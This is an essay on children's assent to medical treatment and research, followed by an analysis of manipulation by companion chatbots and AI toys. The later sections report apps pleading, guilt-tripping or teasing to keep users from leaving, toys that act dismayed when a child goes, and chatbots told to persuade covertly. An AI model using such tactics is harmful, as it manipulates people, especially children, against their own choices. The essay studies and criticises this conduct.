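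Most of the Academy's examples are undramatic, such as a blood test for a nine-year-old, a bed-wetting alarm for an eight-year-old and surgery on a twelve-year-old's malformed ear. In each, the doctor should seek the child's assent as well as her parents' permission, and should realise that overruling her may damage the doctor-patient relationship. The Academy also opposed introducing "assent forms", because it thought of assent as a conversation that no form could replace.

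### When a child's refusal is final

A child's refusal to take part in research is generally final. HHS states that if a child is capable of assent and the board requires it, her dissent prevails even when her parents have given permission. Objecting also takes less understanding than assenting. Spriggs notes that a child who is too immature to assent may still be able to show disapproval, and that researchers may disregard this only in exceptional circumstances. Refusal carries this weight because research aims to produce knowledge that will benefit future patients, and often offers the child no benefit that could outweigh her objection.

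Phase 1 cancer trials are a hard case for this reasoning. They are run to find out how toxic a drug is and how much of it a person can tolerate, and the children who take part are usually terminally ill and have run out of treatments. Parents may understandably still hope for a cure, mistaking the experiment for a treatment, and some ask researchers not to tell the child that she is in a trial. Spriggs argues that neither forcing the child to take part nor hiding the trial from her is justified, because any benefit to her would be incidental.

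Treatment is different because the child stands to gain from it. But the American Academy of Pediatrics still gives considerable weight to a refusal when the care is not essential or can safely wait. It also asks staff to respect a child who holds back for a while because she is afraid or wants to understand more. Nora's doctor could therefore give her ten minutes and some numbing cream, but he couldn't wait until Thursday. Spriggs reports a consensus that children should not be allowed to refuse life-saving treatment, even when their parents support the refusal. An exception is a child who has only a short time to live and whose remaining options are unproven, very burdensome and unlikely to work.

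Age also affects what adults may do about a refusal. Holding a very young child still for a vaccination may be justifiable, but doctors should usually respect an older adolescent's persistent refusal. Spriggs suspects the difference has as much to do with how troubling it is to restrain a near-adult as with how well the adolescent reasons.

The bioethicists Mark Navin and Jason Wasserman, whose view Spriggs discusses, hold that a child's preferences about treatment always carry some moral weight. Overriding them can be right and still involve a moral loss, for which adults owe the child an apology or at least an expression of regret. This helps explain the ban on deception. Nora's fever may justify the needle, but that doesn't mean it justifies lying about it, and a doctor who has lied to her can't very well apologise for overruling her.

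### Why adults should ask

Almost everyone in pediatric ethics agrees that children should have some part in decisions about their care, but there is less agreement about why. *Pediatric Assent in Clinical Practice* (2024), a review of 29 articles, found that the justifications for assent were often ambiguous. This matters in practice because the reason for asking Nora helps determine what adults should do with her answer.

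In *Developing a new justification for assent* (2016), Sibley, Pollard and colleagues criticise the three most common justifications for assent. By "assent" they mean the whole process of involving a child in the decision, whether she agrees or refuses.

Some people justify assent by appealing to children's rights. They argue that a fixed age of consent is unfair to capable children below it, and that adults therefore owe them a part in decisions. Sibley and colleagues reply that age is a proxy for the abilities that matter, and that any workable policy will be wrong about some individuals. Nora has rights as a human being, but a right to take part in decisions she is not yet able to make needs a separate argument, and they don't think the appeal to rights provides one.

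Another justification for seeking a child's assent is that her views are evidence of her best interests. But adults usually cite a child's best interests as their reason for deciding without her. Asking what the adult Nora would have wanted doesn't help, since nobody can know, and her parents' decisions now will help shape who she becomes. This criticism seems too sweeping, because Nora knows better than anyone how frightened she is, and her fear is part of her interests. But the value of her views as evidence wouldn't explain why adults should still ask her when they already know what she will say.

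The most popular justification for assent is respect for developing autonomy, and Sibley and colleagues have two main objections to it. First, assent exists for children who are not competent to decide, so asking which of them are "competent to assent" adds a confusing second kind of competence. Second, partial autonomy would call for partial respect, which they think makes little sense. If adults can override Nora's decision, they argue, the adults are not respecting it at all.

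The second objection is hard to accept. People often give weight to someone's wishes and then decide against them. Nora's refusal might lead the doctor to wait, fetch a more experienced nurse or drop a test he didn't strictly need, even though it would not have stopped an essential test. Giving her refusal this kind of weight is a form of respect, and more or less what the Academy means by weighing a child's view seriously.

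Sibley and colleagues replace these justifications with two of their own. The first is that involving a child lets her practise making decisions while adults protect her from the worst mistakes. Her parents are in charge of this teaching, so a researcher who involves her is partly helping them. If this were the only reason, the researcher could let the parents decide whether to involve her. But a researcher who thinks Nora ought to have a say, although her parents disagree, evidently feels an obligation to Nora herself. The second justification traces this obligation to the child's moral worth, which doesn't depend on her abilities. Asking for her views treats her as someone who matters, and Sibley and colleagues think the value lies in asking rather than in her answer. They cite studies in which children reported distress and anger at being left out of medical decisions, and less anxiety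 when adults included them.

Spriggs doubts that a study is a good place for lessons in decision-making. Research exposes a child to procedures she doesn't need, and she can practise choosing in less fraught settings. The appeal to moral worth avoids this problem, and it applies to a four-year-old as well as to Nora. It also explains why adults should not deceive a child, since a person who consults her only for show is hardly treating her as someone who matters.

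This account is less helpful about refusal. Sibley and colleagues allow that if parents are strongly committed to a study, it may be appropriate to keep trying to persuade a child who has flatly refused. They add that parents often have good strategies for this, and require only that any strategy take account of the child's moral worth. It is unclear whether that would allow parents to sulk or make the child feel guilty. Hohl's conditions for teaching values would at least rule out lies and penalties.

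### The charge that assent is incoherent

In *Assent for children's participation in research is incoherent and wrong*, Baines (2011), an intensive care doctor at a children's hospital in Liverpool, proposes abandoning the requirement of assent for research. If a child is incompetent to decide, he argues, researchers should not ask her to. If she is competent, they should ask for her consent, which carries authority, rather than assent, which is a weaker substitute. According to a commentary on his article, *Dissent about assent in paediatric research*, Baines also finds existing descriptions of assent inadequate and contradictory.

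Other critics would give children more power. *Children's informed signified and voluntary consent to heart surgery* criticizes the law, bioethics and the drug industry for setting high ages for consent, which leaves younger children with no right to information or involvement. On this view, assent is a poor replacement for the consent that many children could give. Steven Joffe, whose complaint is milder, would drop the word "assent" and speak of developmentally appropriate involvement in decisions, but leave the practice much as it is.

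Sibley, Sheehan and Pollard reply to Baines in *Assent is not consent*. They agree that the concept of assent needs clarifying, but they regard assent as a way of engaging with a child about a study, guided by her family's circumstances. This answers the first half of his dilemma, because it means there can be reasons to ask people what they want other than to let them decide. Parents can ask a six-year-old where she would like to go on holiday without leaving the decision to her, though they shouldn't ask if they have already booked the trip.

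The reply doesn't account for the research rule, because under that rule a capable child's answer does more than inform the adults. If Nora refuses, the study goes on without her. Baines could fairly ask why someone incompetent to decide should have a veto. A plausible answer is that refusing and authorising require different abilities. An adult who has badly misunderstood a study cannot give valid consent to it, but she can decline without first passing a test. Nora's veto likewise protects her from being used for other people's benefit, and she doesn't need to judge the study well to have that protection. The same difference between agreeing and objecting matters for adults with dementia.

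### Autonomy as a right, a value and a relationship

In *Why children's research assent matters*, Norberg Wieslander, Godskesen and colleagues (2026) argue that autonomy justifies asking for children's assent, focusing mainly on children with cancer aged seven to fourteen. They distinguish three dimensions of autonomy.

Autonomy as a right protects a child from undue influence and requires others to respect her preferences. It includes a right to stay out of the decision. An exhausted child who freely chooses to let her parents decide is exercising her autonomy. This is different from her parents excluding her because they assume she couldn't cope.

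Adults should promote autonomy as a value. Norberg Wieslander and colleagues recommend that researchers give information in steps, repeat the main points and use the teach-back method, in which the child explains the study in her own words so that the researcher can correct misunderstandings. Researchers should also avoid exaggerating the benefits of a study or making emotionally charged appeals. Sibley and colleagues asked why the mere fact that a child's autonomy is developing should be a reason to involve her. If autonomy is a value, the answer is that adults have a reason to help it grow before it is complete.

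Autonomy is also relational, in that it depends partly on other people. Adults whom a child trusts can act as "scaffolding", helping her to understand a decision and work out what she wants. They can also constrain her, for example when she feels they expect her to take part. A test of Nora's reasoning would miss much of this. A researcher should therefore find out how a child sees the people around her, and may need to talk to her alone.

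Norberg Wieslander and colleagues also challenge the common view that riskier decisions require more maturity. They argue that children who face a relapse or a poor prognosis should have greater authority, because so much is at stake for them. They are less consistent about refusal. They conclude that researchers should always respect a child's dissent, but they also allow that overriding it may be justifiable when, for instance, a study aims to preserve her cognitive function and refusing could leave her unable to make decisions later. The US rule handles such cases through its exception for important benefits available only in research. That exception is open to abuse, since the benefits of research are always uncertain and parents and researchers may overrate them.

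### What children of Nora's age can understand

In *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children*, Hein, De Vries and colleagues (2015) draw on their own study of 161 pediatric patients. They measured the four abilities that make up decision-making capacity using a modified version of the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR), a semi-structured interview about a specific study. They then compared the results with experts' judgments.

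Children aged 11.2 or older were generally competent to decide about taking part in research, while those aged 9.6 or younger generally were not. Children between those ages were in transition. Age explained the most variation in competence, followed by intelligence. Neither the risk nor the complexity of the decision was related to competence as expected, and parents tended to judge their children competent more readily than experts did.

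These cutoffs have several limits. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to test the model on new children. How much ability is enough is also a value judgment, which an interview can't settle. A child may reason well from values that she will soon outgrow, and the interview might not reveal this if the experts missed it too. The findings also concern research, where children usually have time to think and to talk with their parents. Treatment decisions can be rushed and frightening, and people reason worse in those conditions. There is little evidence about treatment. In a pilot study of 17 children deciding about genetic tests for heart disease, all those over twelve were competent.

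At nine, Nora is probably not competent to consent to the asthma study. Assent requires less, and other studies suggest that children her age and younger can do much of what it involves. *Child's assent in research* (Waligora, Dranseika and Piasecki, 2014) reviews several. In one, only 24% of children aged six to nine could define "research", compared with 72% of adults, but 64% could reasonably describe the risks of taking part. In another, most five- and six-year-olds could say what would happen to them in a study, but only 10% understood why anyone was doing it. However, a study of 18 healthy children found that those under nine understood most aspects of a study poorly or not at all.

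Part of the difference may come from how well the researchers explained things and from the children's experience. A girl who has had asthma since she was three knows more about hospitals than most healthy nine-year-olds. Gaps in understanding don't necessarily mean a child can't assent. *Children's Understanding of Informed Assents in Research Studies* includes the argument that a child who cannot grasp the foreseeable risks may still be able to agree or refuse to take part.

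### Fixed ages or individual assessment

Waligora and colleagues propose that researchers should ask all children for assent from school age, which they put at five to seven, and that ethics committees could lower the threshold for particular studies. Researchers would still explain the study differently to different children. Given how much children differ, it seems fairer to assess each one than to rely on age. Waligora and colleagues sympathise with this idea but think it fails in practice, because assessing every child takes time and skill, and researchers in a hurry to recruit will tend to avoid a vague duty.

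Individual judgment can also be biased. Hein and colleagues cite evidence that doctors and researchers tend to judge a child competent when they agree with her decision. A researcher with this bias would judge Nora competent as long as she agreed to join the study. A standardised interview would reduce the bias, but giving it to every patient would be burdensome. The team therefore recommends that researchers obtain consent from both child and parents from the age of twelve, and use individual assessment mainly between ten and twelve or when there is a particular reason for doubt. *Assessing children’s competence to consent in research by a standardized tool* describes a similar system in Dutch law on treatment: parents decide for children under twelve, parents and child must both consent from twelve to fifteen if the child is competent, and patients decide for themselves from sixteen.

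The two proposals set ages for different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. The age at which adults must start asking a child can be low, since consulting a six-year-old who turns out not to understand does little harm, but the age at which her consent carries legal authority has to be higher. Norberg Wieslander and colleagues similarly argue that capacity assessments should shape how a child takes part, not determine whether she can. Erica Salter goes further and argues that evidence about capacity cannot settle who should have authority over a decision, because that is an ethical question.

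### How often anyone asks

Researchers do not always seek assent. Waligora and colleagues describe the Polish part of GABRIEL, a large study of the genetics of asthma, in which nurses took blood samples and nasal swabs from schoolchildren and pricked their skin to test for allergies. The parents consented, but the study plan did not include asking the children for assent. Researchers later gave 706 of the children, aged six to fourteen, a questionnaire. About 54% said their parents had asked for their opinion, and 42% said nobody had.

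In a more recent paper, *Children's participation in assent to paediatric oncology research*, Norberg Wieslander, Frygner-Holm and colleagues (2026) cite a Nordic study in which one-third of patients aged eight or older had no part in the assent process. They interviewed 11 children with cancer, 17 siblings and nine parents in Sweden. Swedish law forbids research on a child under fifteen who understands what it involves and objects, even if her parents have consented. Yet some of the children said that their parents had already decided, and one nine-year-old knew only that two people were coming to talk to him. Some children had been too ill or upset to discuss a study when it began, and researchers rarely came back to explain it once the children felt better. The sample is small, and most of the children had joined a family support programme rather than a drug trial, so the interviews can't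 show how common these experiences are.

Several of the children who did agree had mixed reasons. Ella, a twelve-year-old whose sibling had cancer, said her mother couldn't have forced her to take part but would have been upset if she had refused, so she did it partly for her mother's sake. Emil, who was eleven and also had a sibling with cancer, told his parents he really didn't want to join. They accepted this, but the next day they asked whether he was sure, and he said he could try. His answer was affirmative, as assent requires, and nobody had lied to him or threatened him. He may have changed his mind overnight or realised that his parents were hoping for a different answer.

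## Pressure, and a chatbot that resists a goodbye

Emil found it harder to refuse when his parents asked a second time, though they hadn't threatened him or lied to him. This kind of pressure is manipulative under the pressure account, but it was so slight that few people would accuse his parents of manipulating him. A clearer case is a companion chatbot (a conversational AI system designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant) that pleads with a user to stay when she says goodbye.

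### Between argument and threat

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the pressure account to a 1986 book on informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. They imagine a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced he should take it, but he agrees because he feels intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with the doctor. He could have refused, though it would have been awkward and difficult. Faden, Beauchamp and King count such in-between cases as manipulation. Joel Feinberg similarly arranged ways of getting people to act along a spectrum of force, from compulsion to simple requests, with manipulation somewhere between coercion and persuasion.

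Michael Kligman and Charles Culver argue that manipulation becomes coercion when nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist the incentives. The lower limit of manipulation is harder to find, because even "I'd love you to come" makes refusing slightly awkward. They look for it in the influencer's aims. A manipulator has stopped trying to convince the other person in good faith and instead presses, in a calculated way, on whichever motives seem likely to work. Most of these writers treat pressure as only one way to manipulate people and accept that trickery is another.

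The same displeasure would matter much less coming from the patient in the next bed than from the doctor. So the pressure a remark exerts depends on the words, who says them, and what the listener needs from that person.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot when they could just close the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those in two newer datasets. In the longest conversations, the share rose above half. A farewell clearly signals to the app that the user is about to leave.

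To learn what companion apps do with that signal, the team sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular ones. GPT-4o played the user, making small talk for four messages before a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies contained at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and the only one of the six that sold no premium extras. One app can't prove that commercial motives explain the difference, but it does show that a companion chatbot can respond to a goodbye without manipulation.

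De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on American adults. In the main experiment, 1,161 people with an average age of 42 chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4, and then had to say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit, and participants could leave at once or carry on for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read either one of the manipulative replies or a slightly plainer version of the neutral farewell, and rated how likely they would be to give up an app that sent it.

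| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average seconds spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to give up the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |
| Presses the user to answer a question | 20% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
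| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Acts out holding the user back | 13% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics.

All five replies kept people longer than a neutral farewell did, and none did so by making the conversation more enjoyable. The most effective was a hint that Jessie had one more thing to say, which worked by making people curious. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after every manipulative reply, but not why they stayed longer, so the angry messages were probably short retorts. Guilt explained neither effect, as the researchers had half expected, since people seldom feel guilty toward someone they met 15 minutes ago.

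The team also read 250 conversations in which participants kept writing after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the participant was polite. One participant reassured a chatbot that had said it feared being left alone. When Jessie "grabbed" another by the arm, that participant offered to come back after 8 p.m.

These results could understate or overstate the effect of resisting a goodbye. Jessie was a stranger to the participants, so they had little reason to feel guilty about leaving. A user who has confided in the same character for a year might respond very differently. On the other hand, a timer had told the participants to say goodbye, and some of them may have been happy to keep talking. In that case, Jessie's reply overrode an instruction rather than a wish to leave.

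The pressure account fits some of the replies better than others. The plea and the imaginary grip on the arm make leaving unpleasant, as the doctor's displeasure made refusing unpleasant. The hint of a secret, which held people longest, is a weak example of pressure because it doesn't make leaving unpleasant. It is closer to what Feinberg calls enticement, or to trickery if there is no secret.

### Pressure that everyone can see

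One of Jessie's lines was "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" One participant replied that Jessie was about to stop existing, and added "lol". If manipulation is defined as hidden influence, Jessie's plea hardly counts, because it is made openly. It has to be open to work, since people only feel guilty about a reproach if they notice it.

A defender of the definition could reply that the company's interest in longer sessions is hidden, and often it is. But suppose the app displayed a notice saying that its characters plead with users to keep them online. The notice would make the plea more honest, but it wouldn't remove all of the pressure, and a soft-hearted user might still find it hard to leave.

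An influence can be strong even when people can see it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21.

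The experiment did not isolate the effect of concealment, because the covert chatbot argued only when the topic arose naturally. Its users may have met far less argument than people who spent a whole conversation on the policy. Open argument is also often rational persuasion rather than manipulation. Still, the experiment shows that a definition of manipulation based on hiddenness can miss most of a chatbot's influence.

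Concealing the intent to persuade still makes some difference. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy and had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. The chatbot moved their views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label saying the content was AI-generated made no real difference, and nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. When participants could also read the chatbot's instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points, and they rated the conversation as more manipulative.

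Knowing what a speaker is trying to do therefore seems to be a partial defence. De Freitas's more recent summary of the farewell research, in the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), similarly reports that people who perceive an intent to manipulate are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are poor at detecting manipulation when a chatbot hints at something they will miss. That may be too strong, since adults in the rating experiment judged the hint more manipulative than a neutral farewell, though they were no more inclined to give up the app because of it.

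### Giving in as a mistake

*Manipulation* (Noggle, 2025) develops the proposal that trickery and pressure both work by inducing a mistake. With pressure, the mistake is an akratic, or weak-willed, choice, in which the target does one thing while judging that she ought to do another. On this view, manipulative pressure works only when and because the target chooses akratically.

Many of Jessie's partners seem to have made the kind of mistake Noggle has in mind. They kept saying they were leaving but continued to type. A man who answers one more plea while thinking "I should be asleep" is making that mistake.

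But people can give in to pressure without weakness of will. Suppose a woman's friend will sulk for a week if the woman leaves a party early. She decides that staying another hour is less trouble than the sulking, so she stays. She does what she judges best, because the friend has changed what it is sensible to do. Most people would still say that the friend manipulated her. Noggle could answer that she overestimates the importance of the sulking, or that this is mild coercion rather than manipulation, but neither answer seems right for every such case. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle leaves open whether this claim about weakness of will can convince people.

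A fourteen-year-old who has decided to stop at eleven goes against her own judgment if she continues, but a four-year-old may have no judgment of her own about when to stop. The younger child usually stops playing because her father says it is time for bed, and she may see no reason to. If a talking bear begs her to stay and she does, she has gone against her father's judgment but not her own. The pressure account fits this case better, because the bear has made it harder for her to leave, whatever she thought about bedtime.

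### When the user is eight or fourteen

De Freitas and colleagues studied only adults. They leave adolescents to future research, noting that this group may be more vulnerable to emotional influence. We can therefore only infer how an eight-year-old would respond to Jessie, but we have several reasons to expect the same words to put more pressure on a child.

Leaving a chatbot while it pleads with you to stay takes some self-control. The adults needed it once, during a paid task, but a fourteen-year-old alone at midnight may need it every night, when her judgment is weakest.

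A child may also be afraid of hurting a friend. Of the adults who kept writing after being told that Jessie needed them, more than half replied politely, although they had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. A girl who has been telling the same character about her day since September has the kind of relationship in which guilt usually works. Children take other people's disappointment seriously. Ella, for example, joined a study partly because refusing would have upset her mother.

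Younger children may believe that the character really will be lonely. Evidence from older users suggests that correcting this belief may not solve the problem. Karpas recalls the Tamagotchi, a toy from 1996 with a digital creature on its screen that died if its owner neglected it. Children and adults knew that it wasn't sentient but cared for it anyway. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that nearly all users realise they are talking to an AI, but that knowing this doesn't change how their brains respond.

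The child's belief affects what kind of manipulation takes place. An eight-year-old who stays because she thinks the chatbot will cry all night is being kind. Her mistake lies in what she believes rather than in a weak will, so on Noggle's account the chatbot has tricked her. Her fourteen-year-old sister knows that nobody will cry but feels bad anyway and stays against her better judgment, so the chatbot has pressured her. A reminder that the character is software might help the younger girl if she understood it, but her sister already knows this.

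If a child finds pressure harder to resist, less of it might be enough to manipulate her. Kligman and Culver's test for coercion is based on what anyone could expect of a rational person, and a similar standard for manipulation would set one threshold for everybody. By that standard, "Please don't leave" is close to trivial, since the average adult left in 42 seconds. But a fixed threshold would also wrongly excuse a stranger who told a six-year-old that he would be terribly sad if she went back to her mother, because few adults would have trouble walking away from him.

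Setting the threshold by what each listener can resist has the opposite fault. A very anxious boy may be unable to bear even a slight frown from his teacher, but it would be unfair to call the teacher manipulative for frowning at spilt paint. Speakers often can't know how much a particular person can withstand.

A more workable standard is based on what the speaker should expect of listeners like this one. The doctor in Faden, Beauchamp and King's example ought to know that patients dread displeasing him, and an adult talking to a six-year-old ought to know that six-year-olds hate to make anyone sad. By this standard, the threshold is lower for people less able to resist, but only as far as the speaker could foresee. The upper limit, where coercion begins, would probably be lower too. When Jessie acted out grabbing people by the arm and said "No, you're not going", some adults replied "weirdo"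 or asked whether it was a threat. A small child might think she really wasn't allowed to leave.

A lower threshold would make many ordinary remarks to children suspect unless something else distinguished them. A grandmother may look sad when her grandson puts on his coat, which makes it harder for him to leave. But her sadness is real, and she isn't using it to keep him there. He learns something true about her and may reasonably decide to stay longer. If she feigned that sadness every Sunday to stop him from going home, she would be manipulating him. A chatbot's expression of sadness at a goodbye gives a child no such information, as far as anyone knows, and its main effect is to prolong the session.

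### Toys that object when a child leaves

Children's software put this kind of pressure on its users before chatbots were common. In 2022 the pediatrician Jenny Radesky and colleagues published an audit of apps that preschool children used. One manipulative design they described was "parasocial relationship pressure", in which a character the child is fond of urges her to keep playing or to buy something. Those characters followed a script, but a toy with a language model can respond to what the child has just said, including her reason for leaving.

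In 2025 the consumer group U.S. PIRG tested four such toys for its annual *Trouble in Toyland* report. Data Privacy and Security Insider lists them as a stuffed rocket called Grok, a teddy bear called Kumma, and two robots, Miko 3 and Robot MINI, and gives the group's age range as 3 to 12. According to NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*, the report warned that some of them "act dismayed when you say you have to leave". FlowingData (2025) quotes the testers, who write that two of the toys sometimes discouraged them from leaving when they said they needed to go.

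This is much thinner evidence than the farewell study. The test covered four toys, and the behavior is reported as happening "at times", with no rate given. The test recorded what the toys said to testers but didn't measure whether any child stayed longer or felt guilty about leaving. Still, by the standard of what a speaker should expect, a toy needs to do less than a general chatbot to count as manipulative. A company that sells a bear for three-year-olds can't claim that it had adults in mind, and it can foresee that many of the children will believe the bear's dismay is real.

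Advocates for children object to the friendship itself as well as to what AI toys say at the end of play. The children's group Fairplay told OPB that young children are especially susceptible to "false trust and friendship" with these toys (*Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI*, 2025). Fairplay's *AI Toys Advisory* (2025) says the toys are designed to communicate like a trusted friend and strongly advises families not to buy them. Concern about pressure alone would not justify advice that broad, since a toy could be friendly and still let a child stop playing without protest.

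In another round of tests in January 2026, Common Sense Media, which rates media for families, tried Miko 3, a plush alien called Grem and a stuffed dinosaur called Bondu. Its chief executive, Jim Steyer, told Education Week, in *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026), that the toys had such tendencies and that nobody had tested them on children in a realistic way. Curio, which makes Grem, replied that it designs its products with "parent permission and control at the center". Parents can refuse to buy a toy or take it away at bedtime, but if it has just told a four-year-old how sad it will be without her, they have to deal with her distress when they take it.

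## Exploiting vulnerability, and a friend-like chatbot offered to adolescents

A chatbot that doesn't protest when a child says goodbye can still hold the child's attention by talking like a friend. The pressure account doesn't apply to kind words, because they don't make leaving unpleasant. But Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker argue in *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI* (2026) that phrases such as "I understand you" exploit teenagers' natural drive to attach to their peers and belong.

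The vulnerability account of manipulation tries to explain this charge. An early version is Rudinow's, which defines manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did not list pressure separately because he thought it manipulative only when the manipulator directs it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. Rudinow included the word "supposed" because he was defining an attempt. A salesman who flatters a widow because he thinks she is lonely has tried to manipulate her, even if he is wrong about her loneliness. If she is lonely, a neighbour who is friendly to her without thinking about that has not tried to manipulate her.

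On Cohen's graded view, exploiting a psychological vulnerability is only one of several features of manipulation. A friendly chatbot could exploit a boy's loneliness and still be only weakly manipulative if it was open about how it worked and had no unwanted effects on him. Another feature is how far an influence departs from what people would expect. Children who grow up with friendly chatbots will expect them, so, oddly, the same conduct would become less manipulative just by becoming common.

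### Two replies to a bad day at school

*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) compared a friend-like chatbot with a plainer one in an online experiment with 284 adolescent-parent pairs in the United States. The adolescents were 11 to 15 years old. Of these, 90% had used ChatGPT and 58% had used a companion app.

Everyone read two short conversations, in random order, between a chatbot and a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. In one, the chatbot used a relational style, speaking as if it had feelings for the student or a bond with them. It said that it cared, that it was proud of the student and that it was "always here to listen". In the other, it used what the team calls a transparent style, mentioning that AI doesn't experience feelings and talking about how students in general react to being ignored. The conversations were almost the same length,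 and in both the chatbot encouraged the student to tell the group how they felt.

After each conversation, the adolescents rated the chatbot on five-point scales. They then said which style they would rather use, and parents said which they preferred for their child. Of the adolescents who expressed a view, 67% preferred the relational style, 14% the transparent style, and 19% liked both equally. Among parents, 53% preferred the relational style, 29% the transparent style, and 18% liked both equally.

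| Adolescents' average rating (1–5) | Relational style | Transparent style |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likability | 4.39 | 3.78 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |

The styles differed most in emotional closeness. Kim and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in helpfulness, and conclude that adolescents found the styles similarly helpful. That conclusion is weakly supported, because failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none, and the gap in average helpfulness was larger than the statistically significant gap in trust. If the relational style does help more, adolescents would lose some of that help if chatbots stopped using it.

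The adolescents who preferred the relational style had worse family relationships, as rated by their parents, than those who preferred the transparent style. Their average score was 46.6 against 51.9, on a scale where 50 is typical and 10 points is one standard deviation. They also reported more stress (55.8 against 51.6) and anxiety (51.3 against 44.9), and had worse peer relationships than the adolescents who liked both styles. The groups did not differ clearly in social isolation or depressive symptoms.

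Two-thirds of the adolescents in the sample preferred the relational chatbot, and their average anxiety was close to the norm for their age. The 35 or so who preferred the transparent style were the unusual group, because they were calmer than most.

### What a preference leaves open

The adolescents read another student's conversation and said what they thought of it, but did not talk to either chatbot themselves. The experiment therefore did not measure whether anyone came to rely on a chatbot or saw less of their friends. Enjoying kind words is neither harmful nor a mistake, and neither chatbot tried to get the participants to do anything, so the experiment did not test for manipulation either.

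The link with family trouble and anxiety is also hard to interpret. Unhappy adolescents may be drawn to a friendly chatbot, but using such chatbots could have made some of them unhappier. A third factor, such as their parents' attitudes to technology, might explain both the unhappiness and the attraction to the chatbot.

The transparent chatbot was also stiff, so adolescents may have disliked its coldness rather than its honesty, which several praised in their written comments. It referred to itself as "it" and cited research to a child who had just said she felt left out. A chatbot that warmly said it was only a computer program and that the student's ideas deserved a hearing might have done as well as the relational one, but the experiment did not test this.

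The findings suggest that if a company chose a chatbot's manner by asking adolescents what they liked, it would choose the relational style. Young people with worse relationships at home would be somewhat more likely than others to welcome it.

### Inherent, situational and created vulnerability

Whether that would be exploitation depends partly on where the vulnerability comes from. Some vulnerability is inherent in a person's nature or age, like a toddler's inability to read a contract. Some is situational. For example, a thirteen-year-old who has just changed schools may have nobody to sit with at lunch. Someone's conduct can also create or worsen vulnerability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of gaslighting and "negging", in which a manipulator makes people feel bad about themselves, which may make them easier to manipulate again.

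Children's inherent vulnerability changes as they develop, but it doesn't simply shrink. Young children readily attribute life and feelings to objects, as Radesky and colleagues note, so a six-year-old may think her stuffed rabbit is alive. A fourteen-year-old doesn't, but she cares far more about what her peers think of her. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) explains that the brain systems behind emotion and sensitivity to reward tend to mature before those that support impulse control and long-term planning. This helps explain why adolescents' judgment is uneven and tends to falter when social feedback or an immediate reward is involved.

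Children face new risks as they become more independent. A nine-year-old who uses the family tablet in the kitchen has little chance to confide in a chatbot at midnight, whereas a fourteen-year-old with her own phone can do so every night. But she also needs some of that freedom to learn how to use it.

Children of the same age differ in vulnerability because their situations differ. Neugnot-Cerioli cites a British survey in which 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said that chatting with an AI chatbot felt like talking to a friend. The figure was 50% among children with special educational needs or a health condition that required professional help.

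These differences affect what a company can be expected to know. It can foresee the weaknesses that come with being thirteen, but it can't know in advance that a particular boy has no friends. Its chatbot may have that information within minutes, because he types it. If the product makes him more isolated, the company can hardly treat his isolation as something it merely discovered.

### Trusting a machine that sounds sure

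Children's trust in machines is another possible weakness. In a 2018 experiment, *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer and colleagues asked people to judge which of several lines matched another in length, while three small humanoid robots sometimes gave the same wrong answer aloud. Adults went along with other people in this task but not with the robots. Children aged seven to nine gave the right answer 87% of the time when alone but only 75% of the time with the robots, and about three-quarters of their wrong answers matched what the robots had said. The children were still right most of the time, and the experiment doesn't show whether those who conformed believed the robots or just didn't want to be the odd one out.

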